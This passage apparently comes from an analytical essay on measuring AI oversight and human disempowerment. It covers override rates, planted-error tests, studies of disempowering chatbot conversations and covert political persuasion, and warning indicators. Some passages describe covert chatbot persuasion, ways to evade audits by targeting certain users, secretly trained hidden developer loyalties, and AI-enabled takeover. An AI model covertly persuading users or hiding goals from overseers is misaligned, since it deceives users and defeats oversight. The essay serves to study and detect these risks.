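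Regulators already ask for some of these figures. A checklist from the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), lists the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides as example measures of human oversight. In Britain, *Human review*, guidance from the data regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to log when and why a reviewer overrides an AI decision.

The override rate can look reassuring even when oversight is poor. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Reviewers as good as the experts in *EduPanel* would override 22 of the 50 errors and 95 of the 950 correct decisions. That is nearly 12 percent of all decisions, but they would still miss more than half of the errors. An override rate near zero is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the system is rarely wrong or that nobody is checking.

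Doctors can also use AI on difficult cases without losing control. In the randomised trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented information, in 6.5 percent of responses from the medical model AMIE. They usually caught these, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. A count of AI use would not distinguish them from the radiologists who followed bad advice.

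Where a planted error might hurt someone, researchers can compare decisions made with and without AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another trial, which compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot called PreA. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. Because the trial assigned the chatbot at random, the notes without it are a good estimate of Dahl's p₂. But this test looks for systematic changes. If the chatbot had led some doctors to order a scan and others not to, the two sets of notes might still have looked alike.

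Planted errors also tend to be the kind that testers can easily imagine. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. In the seven that they all missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. If human reviewers share this weakness, tests that contain only false statements will overrate them.

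Another commenter on the disempowerment post points out that oversight can fail even after someone has spotted an error, because the organisation may respond slowly or avoid responding for fear of legal liability. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but can't exercise independent judgment in practice. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) adds that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers. If a system sends people only the cases it is unsure about, nobody sees its confident mistakes. Testers should therefore plant errors before the system sorts its cases, and follow them until somebody corrects the decision.

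### Looking for disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

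They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misstates their view. The definition deliberately excludes mere use, so someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but has not been disempowered.

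Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated that potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, such as by confirming a delusion about a government plot, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Severe potential for distorting value judgments or actions was rarer, but appeared in more than one in 10,000.

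The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude wrote. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent. These rates are low, but among 100 million chatbot conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

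The study also shows that conversation counts can badly mislead investigators. Software development made up about 40 percent of use, but fewer than 1 percent of those conversations had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The figure was about 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle, a much smaller category.

The exact rates are uncertain. More than 95 percent of Claude's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, which is good for common categories but less reassuring for a very rare one. If Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent. The study probably missed some cases too, because the first filter removed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and a user who regrets sending a message may never return to tell Claude. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual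 harm are probably too low for this reason. They also saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether someone was consulting Claude about every decision for months.

People's own reports wouldn't fill this gap. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when there were signs of distorted actions, which often included regret. Self-reports may therefore reveal only the disempowerment that people have noticed.

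The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though it stayed below 10 percent. Sharma and colleagues couldn't establish why. More people may have become comfortable discussing personal crises with Claude, or the mix of rated conversations may have changed. For example, if 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 600 are complaints about simple mistakes, a better model that halves the complaints would raise the worrying share from 5 to about 7 percent without changing the number of worrying conversations. The researchers recommend interviews, randomised trials and studies that follow people across many conversations.

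### Persuasion that a poll would miss

A company could also try to shift opinion a little at a time, without any one conversation looking alarming. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 people. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some got a version that quietly argued against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others got an unmodified chatbot, and some people in this second group had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

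Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations on a three-question scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month changed by about 1 percentage point with covert persuasion and 21 with the open conversation. The 95 percent interval for the 1-point change runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so that question alone couldn't show that covert persuasion had any effect, and the three-question scale only just did. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect, though each had more than 2,300 respondents.

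The effect was small partly because the chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. Forty percent of the people assigned to covert persuasion never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But people with more exposure didn't change their minds more, so the messages themselves were probably weak. They typically contained 54 words about UBI, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

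Even a real 1-point change would be nearly invisible in ordinary polls. To detect a change of size d between two simple random polls, with opinion split near 50 percent, each poll needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ d²

people. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. With d = 0.01, each poll needs about 39,000 people. A 21-point change would need only about 90. Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people could reliably detect a change of about 6 points.

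Most countries would need even larger polls, because not everyone uses the same chatbot. If a chatbot reached 30 percent of voters and moved them by 1 point, the national change would be 0.3 points, and each poll would need about 436,000 people to detect it. A poll also can't show what caused a change. And if the chatbot argued against everyone's existing view, as in the experiment, supporters and opponents would move in opposite directions and the average might not change.

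A change this small could still decide a close election, since 0.3 percent of voters switching sides changes the lead by 0.6 percentage points. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on polarised issues and in high-profile elections. But they deliberately gave their chatbot a restrained instruction, and a company that trained its model to persuade might have a larger effect.

Velez and colleagues suggest auditing chatbots' answers, because covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot tells people. If a chatbot raised a policy in 3.4 percent of ordinary conversations, an auditor who held 100 similar conversations would have a 97 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰). The auditor would still have to compare the answers with those of other chatbots or an earlier version, since policies also come up for innocent reasons. A company could evade the audit by targeting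 only certain users, and then the auditor would need conversations donated by real people. Users may also notice something, since those who got covert persuasion were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it.

### Adding everything into one score

These partial measures could be combined. The AI Power Disparity Index, which researchers proposed in 2025, would use Dahl's definitions to score the base, means, scope and amount of one actor's power over another. For a technology company seeking to influence a government, for example, it would also include the company's costs of exerting influence and the government's costs of complying.

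The proposal starts with four groups: technology companies, governments, universities and the public. Each can have power over the other three, which makes 12 relations. Each relation is scored on six dimensions, giving 72 scores. Splitting the technology sector into ten companies would raise this to 156 relations and 936 scores.

The designers want experts from all four groups to choose the indicators by the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again until the results settle. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous engineer to dominate the discussion, but experts can still agree on a poor indicator. The designers have not yet measured an index, and their proposal, like Dahl's definition, leaves out AI systems that nobody directs.

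A single score would depend heavily on its weights. Suppose a chip maker scores 0.9 for resources and 0.2 for its effect on other people's behaviour, while a chatbot company scores 0.4 and 0.6:

| Weight on resources | Weight on effects | Chip maker | Chatbot company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The two companies swap places when the weight on resources drops below about 44 percent, although neither has changed. No amount of data can show whether the right weight is 40 or 50 percent. The index's designers recognise that its dimensions may not be comparable, and they plan to publish detailed profiles as well as any overall figure.

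*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a similar score for culture, the Cultural Human Influence Index. It is a weighted sum of four parts: how much popular culture people create, how much of its distribution they control, how much they interact with one another instead of with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is. Each jurisdiction would choose its own weights, so the index could reflect differences in what countries value. But two countries with identical cultures could then get different scores, and a government could improve its score by changing the weights.

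Adding scores also lets a high one hide a low one. A country with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same average as a country with 0.5 and 0.5. The square root of the two scores' product is 0.3 for the first country and 0.5 for the second, which makes more sense if success in one area can't offset a collapse in another. Compilers should publish the separate scores whichever formula they choose, and show how the ranking changes across a reasonable range of weights.

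### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose people really have lost influence in 5 percent of markets and agencies. A certain sign appears in 80 percent of these dangerous cases, but also in 20 percent of harmless ones. Of 1,000 cases, 50 are dangerous and 40 of those show the sign, as do 190 of the 950 harmless ones. The chance that a case with the sign is dangerous is therefore

40 ÷ (40 + 190) = 17 percent

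Making the sign more sensitive would hardly help. Even if it appeared in every dangerous case, the chance that a case showing it is dangerous would rise only to 21 percent. If its sensitivity stayed the same but it appeared in 2 percent of harmless cases instead of 20, that chance would be 68 percent. This is a strong argument for funding planted errors and randomised trials instead of more adoption figures, because a useful product is widely adopted almost by definition, even if it doesn't make reviewers miss errors.

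Combining signs can help too. A second sign with the original accuracy would raise the chance from 17 to 46 percent, and a third would raise it to 77 percent. This assumes that a harmless case that sets off one alarm is no more likely than other harmless cases to set off the rest, which is often untrue for AI. A popular writing assistant increases its supplier's revenue, the number of AI-written documents and the hours of use together, so three alarms might be little better evidence than one.

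All these percentages are hypothetical. Nobody has a list of past cases of concentrated AI influence on which to test an indicator, so the real false-alarm rates are unknown. The results depend just as much on the starting figure of 5 percent. If 20 percent of cases were dangerous, the original sign alone would be right half the times it appeared.

### Late figures, learned targets and sudden grabs

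An accurate warning can still come too late. Suppose AI makes 5 percent of an agency's decisions, the share doubles every six months, and the figure takes 18 months to be published. By the time officials read "5 percent", the actual share is 40 percent, and they still need time to act. Official US data on market concentration are far too slow to catch a change like OpenRouter's jump between July and November. Faster figures, however, tend to be noisier.

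People also learn to meet a target once it has consequences. If an agency had to override 5 percent of AI decisions, its reviewers could meet the target by changing trivial details. A supplier near a market-share limit could license its model to companies that sell it under their own names. Even planted errors stop working if reviewers learn to recognise them, so testers would have to keep changing the errors and run the tests unannounced.

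User approval is already a target, because developers train models partly on people's preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores a chatbot's possible answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common, so developers can't count on this kind of training to solve the problem.

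Statistics are least useful against a sudden seizure of power. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts gradual disempowerment with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers more commonly discuss. A president who could run the police with AI instead of officers who might refuse an order could take control in days, before that quarter's economic data came out.

If a developer secretly trained its model to favour the developer's interests only in rare, important situations, the model's market share and everyday answers would look normal until one of those situations arose. Detecting this earlier would require access to the model and its training records, or an employee willing to speak up. Reassuring statistics might even do harm if officials took them as a reason not to investigate.

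### A dashboard that starts an investigation

A sign that is right 17 percent of the time can justify asking a company questions, though it is far too weak to justify breaking the company up. In the example with 1,000 cases, investigators choosing at random would need about 20 investigations to find each dangerous case. Investigating only cases with the sign would reduce that to about six, but would miss the 10 dangerous cases without it, so investigators should still check a few cases at random.

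*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. The paper is about AI systems that escape their operators' control, but the method could also work for influence. Analysts first agree on indicators, the signs they will look for, and then record indications, which are documented cases of those signs. The warning level is 0 if there are no indications, 1 if they appear only in research, 2 for isolated cases in real use, 3 for a consistent pattern across several deployments, and 4 for widespread cases with measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

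On this scale, an experiment in which radiologists follow wrong advice would count as level 1, and the same result in routine tests at several hospitals as level 3. Another forum post, *I started with a workplace question*, also calls for thresholds, based on how often AI shapes consequential decisions and how much influence people keep. Agreeing on the thresholds in advance makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient figure.

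Each alarm should lead to a test that can tell a harmless explanation from a worrying one:

| Alarm | Harmless explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| One model summarises most of a country's court evidence | It is the best product | Have some courts work without it for a week and record the delays |
| Reviewers override fewer AI decisions | The system has improved | Plant errors, including omissions |
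| A chatbot mentions a policy more often | The policy is in the news | Put the same questions to an older version and to competitors |
| Users rate a chatbot more highly | Its answers are better | Interview them a month later about what they believed and did |

A public dashboard called *Tracking AI Influence* aims to collect measures of AI's influence over important parts of society. It shows three key indicators alongside recent news. Its introduction describes AI taking over human roles in labour, creativity, governance, companionship and decision-making, and three indicators can hardly cover all five. It also presents AI's growing importance and people's declining influence as parts of the same shift. The examples of the piano and the cardiologists show that the two don't have to go together, though they may well do so.

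The news feed is useful for finding cases to investigate, but the amount of news is a poor indicator. For example, the OECD's *Analysis Warns of AI Infrastructure Concentration Risks* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, draws on several articles about a few companies' growing control of AI computing power. According to its AI-generated summary, no specific incident or harm has occurred. The OECD doesn't present such entries as its official view. If ten newspapers discussed the same analysis, the number of articles would rise even if no company had bought more chips.

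*Tracking AI Influence* could become more of a warning system by showing each figure's usual range, the date of the underlying data, and the level that calls for an investigation. Someone with access to the companies or agencies involved would also have to agree to carry out the investigation, because a website's publisher can't plant errors in a hospital's AI system or make a court work without its chatbot for a week.
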